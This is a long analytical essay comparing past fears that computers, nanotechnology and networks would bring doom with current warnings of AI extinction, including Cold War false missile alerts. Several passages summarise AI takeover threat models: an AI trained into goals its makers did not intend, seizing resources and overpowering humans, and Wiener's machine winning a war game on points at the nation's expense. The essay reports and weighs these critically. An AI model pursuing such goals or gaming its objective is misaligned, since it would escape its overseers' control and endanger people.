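# Past fears that information technology would bring doom, and what policy scholars say they tell us about AI

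## What is being compared when AI warnings are called another panic?

Since engineers built the first electronic computers in the 1940s, people have warned that computers and networks would lead to machines taking control, accidental nuclear war, mass unemployment, total surveillance, a worldwide computer failure at the start of 2000, a crippling cyberattack and lasting damage to children. The newest warning is that artificial intelligence (AI) could wipe out humanity. Scholars of information technology policy disagree about how much weight to give the older warnings when judging this one.

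According to a January 2026 news release from the Georgia Institute of Technology, Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy there, had never seen any technology hailed as a harbinger of doom until AI, in four decades of studying information technology policy. This is the press office's paraphrase, so the words "any" and "doom" should not be read too strictly. Mueller does not share the fear, and in *The Myth of AGI* traces it to three linked fallacies about artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across almost all mental tasks, though definitions are disputed.

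Other sceptics hold nearly the opposite view of the history. Kitson (2026), in *Don't panic! It's always been like this!*, writes that an "unnecessary and overblown existential panic" has come with every new technology. In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, calls AI "the latest in a series of panics" and says all the others proved wrong. President Trump has made a similar argument. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, reported that he had grouped AI warnings with climate change and the Russia investigation. A week later, Trump wrote that "the same people" who had predicted death from global warming within twelve years were now predicting it from AI. Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026) quotes the post and corrects its climate science. The next day,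 Trump used the parallel at the United Nations to reject AI regulation, as Kovac (2026) reported in *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*.

Some doubters say that AI fears have no precedent, while others say that they have many. Both groups can be right only if they mean different things by "doom".

### What the AI warning claims

The best-known AI warning is a single sentence that hundreds of scientists and executives signed in May 2023. They included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but not the leaders of Meta. The sentence, printed in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranks that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. It gives no probability, date or account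 of how extinction would happen, so someone who put the chance at one in a hundred could honestly sign it.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, go much further. They run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has worked on the problem for two decades, and they think extinction is the default result of building superhuman AI by anything like current methods. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) lays out the steps:

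1. Developers do not design a modern AI system part by part. A training process adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs come out right, and nobody can read from those numbers how the system will behave in new conditions.
2. Training selects for behaviour and shapes the underlying goals only indirectly. Evolution favoured people who sought energy-rich food, and what it produced was a taste for sweetness, which people now satisfy with sucralose, a sweetener with no energy in it. An AI trained to win human approval could end up with goals just as far from what its makers wanted.
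3. A capable system would pursue such goals persistently and take the resources it needed. It would need no malice, any more than people need malice towards orangutans to clear their forests.
4. People would lose the contest. Nobody can predict the moves by which a strong chess program will beat a human player, but the result is not in doubt.

Each step is open to challenge. A reviewer for Lawfare, a site on law and national security, judged the thesis unproven because it depends on three unsettled questions: how hard it is to give an AI the intended goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman system. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. They call the plausibility of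 AI escaping human control "highly contested".

The estimates of individual researchers fall between the cautious sentence and the confident book. *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction* (Mason, 2026) reported two from September 2026. Jacob Coxon, on resigning from Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it could "kill us all" before the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still works there, put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. Unlike most warnings about technology, Hubinger's forecast gives a probability and a time frame.

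The American public is worried too, though its worry is harder to define. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five random-sample surveys and found more negative than positive views of AI in each. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and 9% were more excited than concerned. Pew's yearly figures, in *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026), show that the concerned share rose from 38% to 52% between 2022 and 2023 and has hardly changed since.

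Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 38% of Americans were very concerned, and 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI could threaten human survival. Roser takes the combined 73% as the share who believe the risk exists, which seems fair, but the figure doesn't show how large they think the risk is. In the same poll, a majority (52%) worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own.

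### Panic, inflation and false alarm

Calling all this a panic adds a judgment to the figures. The British sociologist Stanley Cohen made "moral panic" a term of social science in 1972, in a book about the public reaction to clashes between two youth groups, the mods and the rockers. The term means widespread alarm about a group or practice that is out of proportion to the harm the group or practice does. The Los Angeles Times column *The freak-out over AI data centers is creating a moral panic* (2026) gives an example from the 1980s, when Christian groups in the United States warned that the game Dungeons & Dragons opened young players to possession by demons. A poll can measure alarm, but judging whether the alarm is disproportionate requires a separate estimate of the harm.

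A "technopanic" is a moral panic about a technology. *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* (Thierer, 2013) defines it as a strong reaction among the public, politicians and academics when new media or technologies appear or come into use, "especially by the young". The fear of sexual predators on the social network MySpace, around 2008, is a typical case. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) applies the word to the AI warnings of 2023 and 2024, and quotes the 2013 definition without its last four words. The omission is understandable, since extinction would not threaten the young in particular, but it stretches a term made largely for worries about teenagers and their media to cover a different kind of claim. The word also presupposes that the alarm is excessive, so it is a poor label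 for a warning still in dispute.

Thierer also borrows the term "threat inflation" from the study of foreign policy. The political scientists Jane Cramer and Trevor Thrall use it for attempts by elites to raise concern about a threat beyond what a disinterested analysis would justify. Thierer's example is talk of a "digital Pearl Harbor" in cybersecurity debates. A critic who uses the term blames the speaker rather than a frightened public. To support the charge, the critic needs a disinterested analysis of the threat, and analysts disagree about the risk of extinction from AI.

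These three terms describe how people react to a warning, and two others describe what would have happened if nobody had acted on it. A false alarm is a warning of a harm that would not have come even if nobody had acted. One example is Yudkowsky's claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010", which Shariatmadari (2025) recalls in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*. An averted harm is one that did not come because people acted on the warning. The usual example is severe damage to the ozone layer, which governments and industry prevented by replacing the chemicals that were destroying it.

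Panics and false alarms are different, though easily confused. A panic can form around a real danger. The Los Angeles Times columnist gives the example of the fear of child abduction in the late 1970s, which began with actual abductions. Yudkowsky's nanotechnology warning, on the other hand, was a false alarm that caused no public panic.

### Four grades of feared harm

Warnings also differ in what people stand to lose, a difference that lists of past panics tend to omit. Most warnings about computers and networks fall into four levels of severity.

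| What is at stake | Examples of the warning |
|---|---|
| Morals or minds | Comic books, video games or social media will corrupt or damage the young |
| Livelihoods or liberty | Automation will end paid work; computer files will end privacy |
| The systems society runs on | Computers will fail together at the start of 2000; a cyberattack will cripple a country |
| Human survival | A computer error will start a nuclear war; AI will kill everyone |

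The grade depends on what the warner claimed, not on what would really have happened. Lewis regards nuclear weapons as the only technology ever built that could cause an existential catastrophe, while the essay *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), in the magazine Palladium, treats even a nuclear war with a hundred million dead as something people would rebuild from. Many of those who warned of nuclear war plainly meant the end of humanity, so their warnings are graded on that claim, whichever view of the danger is correct.

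The typical list of past panics mixes fears of different grades. PJ Media's *AI Is Going to Destroy Us All* (2026), an opinion column on a conservative site, groups fears that films, radio and recorded music would ruin the culture with fears about computers stopping at the start of 2000 and the hole in the ozone layer. It also mentions an old worry that train travel would destroy the human body, which fits none of the four grades well. Most of the entries about media belong in the top row of the table. They are good evidence that people worry about new media, but much weaker evidence about warnings of extinction, because hardly anyone who feared the radio expected it to kill everyone.

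AI attracts warnings of every severity at once, which adds to the confusion. The Los Angeles Times column is about local opposition to data centers, and a reader could agree with all of it and still sign the 2023 statement. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* rejects the extinction claim but accepts that AI threatens jobs, floods the internet with junk and concentrates power in one industry.

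Mueller's remark and the "every technology" reply are therefore about different things. Mueller is talking about doom, the bottom row. The reply is true if any sort of fear counts, and most of its examples come from the rows above. One can believe both that nearly every new medium frightened somebody and that almost none of them led experts to warn of extinction.

Both claims need qualifying when they are applied to fears about survival. Kitson's "every new technology" is too broad. Palladium's essayist, who is skeptical of doom predictions, looked for popular fears that technology would destroy civilization and found none in the Industrial Revolution of the late eighteenth century. In the age of railways and electric light, the essayist found only a worry among intellectuals that coal would run out. By this account, such fears took hold after the First World War and then recurred over bombing,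 fallout, overpopulation, pollution and global warming. These fears are a more serious precedent than the panic over comic books. They also count against Mueller's remark taken literally, since fears of nuclear winter and of an uninhabitably hot planet both spread within the last four decades or so. But none of them was about information technology, which is Mueller's field, and the remark may well hold there. Even so, it covers only the period since the mid-1980s, when computers had already been in use for forty years.

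### Four verdicts on a past warning

A warning whose time is up can have ended in four ways.

A warning came true if the harm arrived at roughly the predicted scale and by roughly the predicted route. It came true in another form if something recognisably similar happened but with a different cause, size or set of victims. One warning on Lewis's list may fit the second category. In 2019 a pundit warned that the next pandemic would quickly cause deaths in the tens of millions, and Lewis counts this as wrong because Covid-19 killed, by his figure, 7 million over three years. The number was too high, but a pandemic came within a year, so grouping the warning with the zombie apocalypse, as Lewis does, ignores most of what it got right.

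The other two verdicts are that people averted the harm, or that the warning was a false alarm because the harm never came. Many warnings have no date, and for those "never came" can only mean "has not come so far". The AI extinction warning has no verdict yet, and Hubinger's decade runs to 2036.

"Averted" is the hardest of the four to establish, because the predicted harm doesn't happen in either an averted disaster or a false alarm. Successful prevention therefore makes the original warning look mistaken, an effect known as the preparedness paradox. Writers disagree, for example, about how to classify the depletion of the ozone layer. PJ Media's columnist lists it among the panics that came to nothing. Palladium's essayist lists pollution among the failed apocalypses, then explains that wealthy countries mandated cleaner industry and that substitutes replaced the chemicals that were depleting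 the ozone. Yudkowsky and Soares, according to the AI Frontiers summary, cite the ozone episode as proof that humanity can deal with a crisis when it tries.

To claim that a predicted harm was averted, someone has to show that the harm was coming, that people acted because of the warning, and that their action stopped it. The second point is usually documented. The other two depend on what would have happened if nobody had acted, and the people best placed to judge that are often those who did the work or paid for it, who have their own reasons to believe it was needed. The best outside check is a comparison with places that had the same problem and did little about it. If they came to no harm, the warning was probably exaggerated, unless their problem was smaller to begin with or they benefited from repairs that others had made.

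## Was any earlier information technology said to threaten human survival?

Mueller's remark about harbingers of doom covers only his four decades in the field. The written record goes back further and includes several people who wrote that machines would permanently rule humanity or destroy it. Nearly all of them meant thinking machines, so their warnings are early versions of the AI warning and poor evidence that anyone thought databases, telephones or the internet threatened human survival.

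### Butler's domesticated humans

The oldest of the well-known texts predates the electronic computer by about eighty years. On 13 June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by Samuel Butler, who signed it "Cellarius". Butler was a young English sheep farmer who later became a novelist. He applied Charles Darwin's theory of evolution, published less than four years earlier, to machinery. He argued that people keep and improve the machines that serve them best, so usefulness to people shapes machines as natural selection shapes animals. People also keep giving machines more "self-regulating, self-acting power", which Butler expected to do for machines what intellect had done for humans. He predicted that in the course of ages people would find themselves the inferior race.

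Butler expected machines to keep people much as people keep horses and dogs, rather than wipe them out. Machines would treat people well because they would need people to feed them, repair them and build their offspring. He thought machines might one day reproduce without help, but only in the very distant future. In the Georgia Tech release, Mueller similarly says that AI would need its own power supply, infrastructure and something like robots before it could do without people. But Butler thought that machines' dependence on people would save people only from slaughter, not from becoming servants. Permanent domestication would probably still count as an existential risk.

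Butler wrote that nobody "of a truly philosophic mind" could doubt this outcome, and that the remedy was to destroy every machine. If that was impossible, he added, it proved that people were already slaves. It is unclear how much of this he meant, since the letter has a long footnote on the evolution of the tobacco pipe and closes by presenting the whole subject "gratis" to the members of the Philosophical Society.

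No real government adopted the idea, but Butler imagined one that did in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), where the inhabitants of a remote country have destroyed most of their machines. Atmore's *Notes on the Argument-Structure of Samuel Butler's 'Book of the Machines'* describes how they hold technology back as a matter of public policy.

### Electronic brains

On 14 February 1946, the US Army and the University of Pennsylvania introduced the American public to the computer by showing reporters ENIAC, a 30-ton electronic calculator. Martin (1995), in *ENIAC*, studied 43 newspaper articles and 5 journal articles from 1946 and 1947, mainly by their headlines. Reporters called the machine a brain, a robot, a wizard and a "mechanical Einstein". The Los Alamos Times called it "a mathematical Frankenstein", but was describing its ability to do sums very fast without human mistakes. None of the headlines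 that Martin reproduces mentions a danger to human survival. Newspapers were more likely to exaggerate what the machine could do. A Philadelphia cartoon, for example, showed government officials standing in front of ENIAC, waiting for it to solve a problem of prices and wages.

Martin's sample is limited because the clippings come from the papers of two computer pioneers, John Mauchly and John Atanasoff, and because a headline can leave out a gloomy paragraph further down. Kitson's column on TechCentral.ie gives a much darker account, in which newspapers of the 1940s warned that "the controlled monster" might become "the monster in control" and turn people into "degenerate serfs". Kitson doesn't name any newspapers, and none of Martin's headlines resemble those phrases.

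British writers seem to have been more uneasy by the end of the decade, though not always about anything grave. In July 1949 a columnist in The Spectator (1949) wrote of a "monster" and professed alarm at a rumour from America that people would eventually use calculators to work with words. He also worried about using them for public statistics, because a frayed wire on the eve of polling day might make the machine print the name Smithson 586,792 times.

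Alan Turing, the mathematician who worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer in 1936, provoked a more serious reaction. In June 1949 he told The Times that he saw no reason why a machine should not enter any field of the human intellect and "eventually compete on equal terms". Illtyd Trethowan, a Benedictine monk, wrote to the paper urging responsible scientists to dissociate themselves from Turing's programme. He mentioned Butler's Erewhonians and the possible hostility of machines, and wondered how far the country's rulers shared Turing's opinions.

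In *Can digital computers think?*, a talk for the BBC's Third Programme, Turing (1951) considered the danger that a machine that could think might think better than people do. Even if people kept it subservient, for instance by cutting the power at strategic moments, they would "feel greatly humbled" as a species. Turing expected this to happen within a thousand years, if it happened at all, and called the prospect "remote but not astronomically remote". In another talk from about the same time, he left out the reassurance about cutting the power. He said that machines would not die, that they could sharpen their wits on one another, and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in *Erewhon*.

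Turing compared the danger from machines to that of being outdone by a pig or a rat, and argued that the danger from machines was "much closer". People don't worry about pigs, he argued, because they have lived beside them for so long without seeing them get much cleverer. Kitson wrongly presents the comparison as Turing laughing the danger off.

Scholars still disagree about whether Turing was serious. Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers, called these passages "comic-strip stuff", while others read them as satire aimed at intellectuals who feared for their own standing. Turing had been making versions of the argument since 1947, so it was hardly a passing joke. But he asked for no safeguards, wanted the machines built, and never explained why machines in control would do people any harm beyond the humiliation.

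### Wiener and Good on losing control

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, filled that gap some years later. He had worked on aiming guns during the war and then founded cybernetics, the study of communication and control in animals and machines. In January 1950, a Time cover story reported his forecast that a "second industrial revolution" would devalue the human brain. This was a warning about work rather than survival. Many colleagues accused him of sensationalism. Howard Aiken, who designed Harvard's computers, was "infuriated" by any suggestion that they could think, according to the Saturday Evening Post's *You’re Not Very Smart After All* (1950).

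In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, published the same year, Wiener discussed a French friar's idea of a machine that would govern whole populations. He worried that a small group of people might use such a machine to control everybody else, but he thought it was far too crude to seize power itself.

Ten years later Wiener was worried about the machines themselves, partly because Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had written a draughts program that learned from play and came to beat him. In "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation", which Science published in May 1960, Wiener argued that a learning machine can find strategies its designers did not foresee. It may also act so fast that people understand what it is doing only when it is too late to interfere, so they need to be sure that the goal they give it at the start is the one they really want. His example was a machine that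 learns strategy from war games. If the rules for scoring a victory leave out something the country cares about, the machine may win on points and sacrifice the nation's survival.

Wiener wanted scientists to think much further ahead about how people would use their inventions. He gave no date or probability, and he didn't call for a law. Samuel replied in the same journal that September. He wrote that a machine has no will and that, apart from malfunctions, it puts out only what people have put in. That was a fair description of the computers of 1960, but Wiener's argument doesn't depend on a machine having a will, only on a program effectively pursuing a badly stated goal. The disagreement has lasted. Mueller says that computer scientists can reprogram a machine if it does something wrong, whereas Wiener doubted that they would always notice in time.

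Western governments did not take up the matter. The Soviet press attacked Wiener, but its objection was ideological and did not concern danger from the machines. History News Network's *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* describes how writers took one hostile article as a signal from the authorities. In 1951 the psychologist Mikhail Iaroshevskii called cybernetics a "modish pseudo-theory" that reduced human thought to operations with signs.

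I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken German codes with Turing during the war, added the other half of the modern argument. His 1965 paper "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" defines such a machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of even the cleverest person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century, but nobody did.

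Good wrote little about the danger in 1965 beyond that proviso, though he is often quoted as a prophet of doom. He opened the paper by declaring that human survival depended on building the machine early, and he wanted more research. By 1998 he had changed his mind. In autobiographical notes from that year, which James Barrat describes in the book *Our Final Invention*, Good suspected that "survival" should be "extinction", because competition between nations would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

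Two more warnings from the 1990s fall within Mueller's four decades. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, told a NASA-sponsored symposium in 1993 that superhuman intelligence would be technically possible within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. Kevin Warwick, a British professor of cybernetics, argued in *March of the Machines* (1997) that intelligent machines would probably displace people, who might be unable to stop them. Both forecasts were public, though Mueller may not have seen them.

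### Joy's warning and the reply

Bill Joy reached a wider audience in April 2000 with "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay in Wired, a magazine that usually celebrated new technology. Joy was chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems and had written software that much of the early internet ran on.

Joy warned about three technologies: genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building things at the scale of molecules) and robotics. Unlike a bomb, which goes off once, an engineered microbe, a molecular machine or a robot might copy itself and get out of control. Nuclear weapons also need rare materials and large installations, whereas he thought the newer technologies would need mainly knowledge, which would put them within reach of small groups or even individuals. He expected that by around 2030 computers would be about a million times as powerful as in 2000, which he thought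 would be enough to make robots as intelligent as people.

Joy cited the philosopher John Leslie's estimate that the risk of human extinction was at least 30%, but gave no estimate of his own. He proposed that people stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge, which he called "relinquishment". Inspectors would check compliance, as under arms treaties, and scientists would take an oath like the one doctors take. Joy thought verification would be difficult but possible. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, reads the proposal as a call to outlaw the research and objects that a ban would drive it into private laboratories that nobody monitors.

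John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, replied within weeks in the magazine The Industry Standard. They had just published *The Social Life of Information*, a book about why confident predictions of the end of paper, offices and universities kept failing. They accepted that Joy's technologies were powerful but complained that he had described a juggernaut and left out everything that might steer or stop it.

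Brown and Duguid argued that technologies change societies, but governments, courts, professions, markets and protest movements also change technologies, so the two develop together. Someone who projects only the technology forward will expect it to lead straight to either paradise or ruin. They also accused futurists of counting "1, 2, 3 ... a million", meaning that futurists treat all the later steps as trivial once somebody has taken the first.

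They then went through Joy's list. Genetically modified crops had looked unstoppable a year earlier, but protests and consumer boycotts had since put the industry on the defensive, and the seed company Monsanto had suspended work on plants that produce sterile seeds. Nanotechnology was still so immature that nobody could say how society would respond to it. Robots lacked a social existence, and people learn language, reasoning and common sense by living among others.

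Brown and Duguid's general argument is good, since a forecast that leaves out institutions is incomplete, but their examples prove less than they wanted. Institutions slowed genetically modified crops because campaigners had raised an alarm, which is roughly what Joy was trying to do, and farmers in the Americas still went on to plant them very widely. The point about robots has aged worst, because language models have learned fluent conversation and a good deal of common sense from text that people wrote, without living among anyone. Institutions also need time to react, and Wiener worried that machines would not give them that time.

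### What became of Joy's three technologies

Nanotechnology produced the most vivid of the fears. The engineer Eric Drexler had introduced "grey goo" in *Engines of Creation* (1986), where he imagined a machine of molecular size that builds a copy of itself in 1,000 seconds. Both machines then do the same, and so on. Ten hours contain 36 such periods, so the number of machines after ten hours is

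$$2^{36} \approx 68.7\ \text{billion}.$$

The self-copying machines would outweigh the Earth in less than two days. Drexler added that they would run out of chemicals long before then, but popular versions tend to leave that out. The arithmetic shows only how fast something doubles while its supplies last. It was up to chemists to judge whether anyone could build such a machine and whether it could feed on ordinary matter. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, argued that the tiny mechanical fingers in Drexler's scheme would be too fat and too sticky to place atoms one by one.

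In 2003 the British government asked the Royal Society, the national academy of science, and the Royal Academy of Engineering to review nanotechnology. Kitson credits the inquiry to the future King Charles, who had raised the subject with the Society but never spoke of grey goo. The review, published in July 2004, found no evidence that self-copying nanomachines would be possible in the foreseeable future. It told regulators to worry instead about loose nanoparticles and nanotubes, which might be toxic, and advised against releasing them into the environment until more was known. That year Drexler said he wished he had never used the term "grey goo", and he and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing did not need free-roaming machines that copy themselves.

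Kitson remembers grey goo as a full-blown media event, while Palladium's essayist says it stayed niche and never caused much public anxiety. A survey for the 2004 review supports the essayist's account: only 29% of British adults had heard of nanotechnology, and 19% could offer any definition of it. Forty years after Drexler's book, nobody has built a grey goo machine, and no ban was needed to prevent it, so it seems to have been a false alarm so far.

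Genetic engineering is harder to judge. In 2002 researchers in New York State assembled a working poliovirus from pieces of DNA ordered by mail, and in 2005 another team reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus. Joy and the inventor Ray Kurzweil protested in The New York Times against the publication of the 1918 virus's genome. By then the US government had created a board to advise it on biological research that others might misuse. Nobody has shown that an engineered organism caused a pandemic, though the origin of Covid-19 remains in dispute. If the danger was real, controls of the kind that Brown and Duguid expected may have helped to avert it.

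Joy's third fear has simply become the AI warning. His date of around 2030 has not yet arrived.

### Did the fear begin in 1945?

An essay in Palladium argues, with good evidence, that popular fear of technological apocalypse began a generation before the atomic bomb, which is often assumed to have started it. On either account, Turing, Wiener and Joy were all addressing an audience that was already afraid. In a 1932 parliamentary debate on disarmament, Clement Attlee, the future prime minister, predicted that "civilisation will be wiped out" unless nations restrained air warfare. In 1930, the novelist Olaf Stapledon had described the gassing of Europe's entire population in *Last and First Men*. Statesmen acted on this fear by creating the League of Nations and agreeing in the Washington Naval Treaty to limit their warships.

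Writers also imagined machines as a threat to human survival. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", artificial workers exterminate almost all of humanity. E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909) comes closer to modern information technology. People live alone in underground cells, talk to one another through screens, and die when the system that supports them breaks down. Because these works are fiction, they don't show that people expected such a catastrophe, but they do show that the idea existed before 1945.

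According to the essayist, people began after the Second World War to name a particular technology and to expect the disaster within their own lifetimes. The warnings about machines fit this pattern fairly well, though the change came later. Butler spoke of ages and Turing of a millennium, while Good spoke of 35 years, and Vinge and Joy of about 30.

In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot looks much further back and finds ancient stories about the end of the world in the talk about AI. Thelot concludes that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of old anxieties. The resemblance may well explain the story's appeal, but it can't show that the mechanism they describe is wrong. Wiener's example of a badly scored war game, for instance, doesn't draw on prophecy.

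### What governments did before 2023

Governments worried that a computer error could start a nuclear war, but the deaths would have come from the weapons. For most of this history, the idea that machines might themselves displace or destroy humanity had almost no effect on policy.

The clearest early sign that American policymakers had noticed fears like Joy's is the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, which President George W. Bush signed in December 2003. It told officials to consider, among other ethical concerns, artificial intelligence "which exceeds human capacity". Congress also ordered a study on the responsible development of self-replicating nanoscale machines. But the same law authorised about $3.7 billion over four years to speed up nanotechnology, nearly the opposite of relinquishment.

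Thirteen years later, in October 2016, a report from President Obama's National Science and Technology Council addressed superintelligent AI directly and concluded that long-term concerns about it should have "little impact on current policy". The same year, Eden warned officials that the world could not risk a "policy vacuum" on the subject. Britain's 2021 National AI Strategy went a little further, saying the government took seriously the long-term risk of AI with the wrong goals, but this was a small part of a strategy mainly about growth and skills.

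Taken literally, Mueller's remark is wrong, since Vinge, Warwick and Joy all published such warnings within his four decades. But it is largely right as a comparison between AI and other information technologies, because the warnings about survival were nearly always about thinking machines, and the main exceptions, Joy's microbes and nanomachines, were not information technology. It also fits the experience of a policy scholar, because none of these warnings became a major concern for governments before 2023. In November of that year, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration at Bletchley Park acknowledging that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

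## Did computer errors ever bring nuclear war close?

By the 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union both depended on computers to detect whether the other side had launched nuclear missiles. The fear that a computer error would start a war was therefore about technology already in use, unlike the intelligent machines that Wiener, Good and Joy warned about, which did not exist when they wrote. From 1979, people with this fear could also point to several occasions when the computers had been wrong.

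### How a warning reached the people who decided

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and the Soviet Union, and one fired from a submarine offshore takes much less. Either could destroy bombers and missiles still on the ground, so commanders wanted to know about an attack within minutes. Only computers could sort the sensor data that fast.

Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, described the American system for the Senate. Satellites looked for the heat of rocket engines, and radars then looked for the missiles. The two methods relied on different physical effects, so the same fault was unlikely to cause false detections in both. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), inside a mountain in Colorado, analysed the data and sent the results to the Pentagon's command centre, a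 backup centre in Maryland, and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. All four command posts also received some sensor data directly.

When something looked suspicious, officers at the four posts conferred. At the lowest level, duty officers held 1,544 conferences over routine events in 1979 and 78 over possible threats to North America. The next level, a threat assessment conference, brought in senior commanders and set off precautions to protect the forces. There were four in 1979 and the first half of 1980. The highest-level conference would have brought in the president, but nobody had ever called one.

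One of the four began on 3 October 1979, when a radar in Oregon mistook a falling piece of a rocket for a submarine-launched missile. The Pentagon called William Odom, a White House military aide, at four in the morning. Odom found the call "chilling" and wondered how to use the four or five minutes that remained, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

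### November 1979: a test on live screens

Early on 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet attack. Staff were testing the computers with software that simulated such an attack, and the simulation had somehow reached the live warning display. Wright (2015) explains in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that the error was so alarming because it had the pattern of an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and missile silos, while earlier errors had not looked much like a war. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would have directed a nuclear war, though he was not on board.

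The memorandum *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) includes, as an attachment, the explanation that Harold Brown, the defence secretary, sent President Carter. Within 60 seconds, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed evidence inconsistent with a real attack. For example, NORAD's display showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines, but the radars were working normally and had detected none, and the satellites had detected no launches. In less than six minutes, the officers had concluded that the attack was not real.

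Accounts disagree about how far the alert went. Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, writes that American bombers and missiles went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear force. Brown's top-secret account to the president is the better evidence, although he had an interest in sounding reassuring.

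The best-known story about these alerts is also uncertain. Robert Gates, who later became defence secretary, heard it from Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser. Gates wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski to say that 250 missiles were coming, then rang again to say 2,200. Brzezinski knew that the president would have three to seven minutes to decide on retaliation. He was a minute from calling Carter when Odom rang a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) dates the calls to November 1979, while Kimball dates them to June 1980.

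NORAD's commander later admitted that his staff could not reproduce the failure, although the press had heard that someone loaded the wrong tape. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer but was refused for lack of funds. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, wrote privately to Carter that the mistake was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Marshal Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, thought the administration's draft reply was insulting and worried about official "complacency" over false alerts.

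Four months later, test data entered the live system twice in two days. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980), an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position on 6 March. The testers had warned every command post beforehand, and no forces reacted.

### June 1980: a 46-cent chip

NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a filler message to show that the lines worked. It had the same form as an attack warning, but with zeros for the missile counts. In late May 1980, a communications computer began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random. On 28 May, Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and nobody acted on it.

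The fault returned at about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter, gives most of the timeline.

| Minutes after the first false display | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's display shows 2 missiles from submarines, and soon 200 |
| Under 2 | SAC orders its bomber crews to board and start their engines |
| 6 | SAC's display shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
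| 12 | The Pentagon's display begins to show 200 missiles, and its duty officer calls a conference |
| Soon afterwards | The display shows 220 missiles that have all landed already, and the officer calls a threat assessment conference |
| 32 | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

Officers doubted the warning almost from the start. SAC called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. Hart and Goldwater list three reasons the command posts gave for dismissing the warning: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different posts were being warned of different attacks.

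Hart and Goldwater say the Pentagon officer called the threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everybody knew there was no threat. But calling the conference also started preparations for take-off, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed that no attack was under way.

The error came back on 6 June, while NORAD was running the same equipment to try to reproduce it. SAC's screen showed 2,000 missiles, the Pentagon's showed 6, and the backup centre's showed 2,020. A program NORAD had installed to catch the error failed, and SAC's crews started their engines again. The alert lasted 17 minutes.

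Investigators blamed a 46-cent chip, but the design around it was just as much at fault. NORAD could not see what it was sending to the other posts, and its messages lacked even the standard checks for transmission errors. Brown was more worried than he had been in November. He told Carter that the situation was "very serious" and that repeated false alerts must not lead people to ignore a real one. In July he added that testers could not get the suspect chip to fail again, and Carter wrote an exclamation mark beside that sentence.

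### September 1983: five missiles

The Soviet incident came at a worse time. In 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told his officers that their main objective was not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) confirm that senior Soviet officials feared a Western first strike in 1983, to varying degrees. On 1 September that year, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board.

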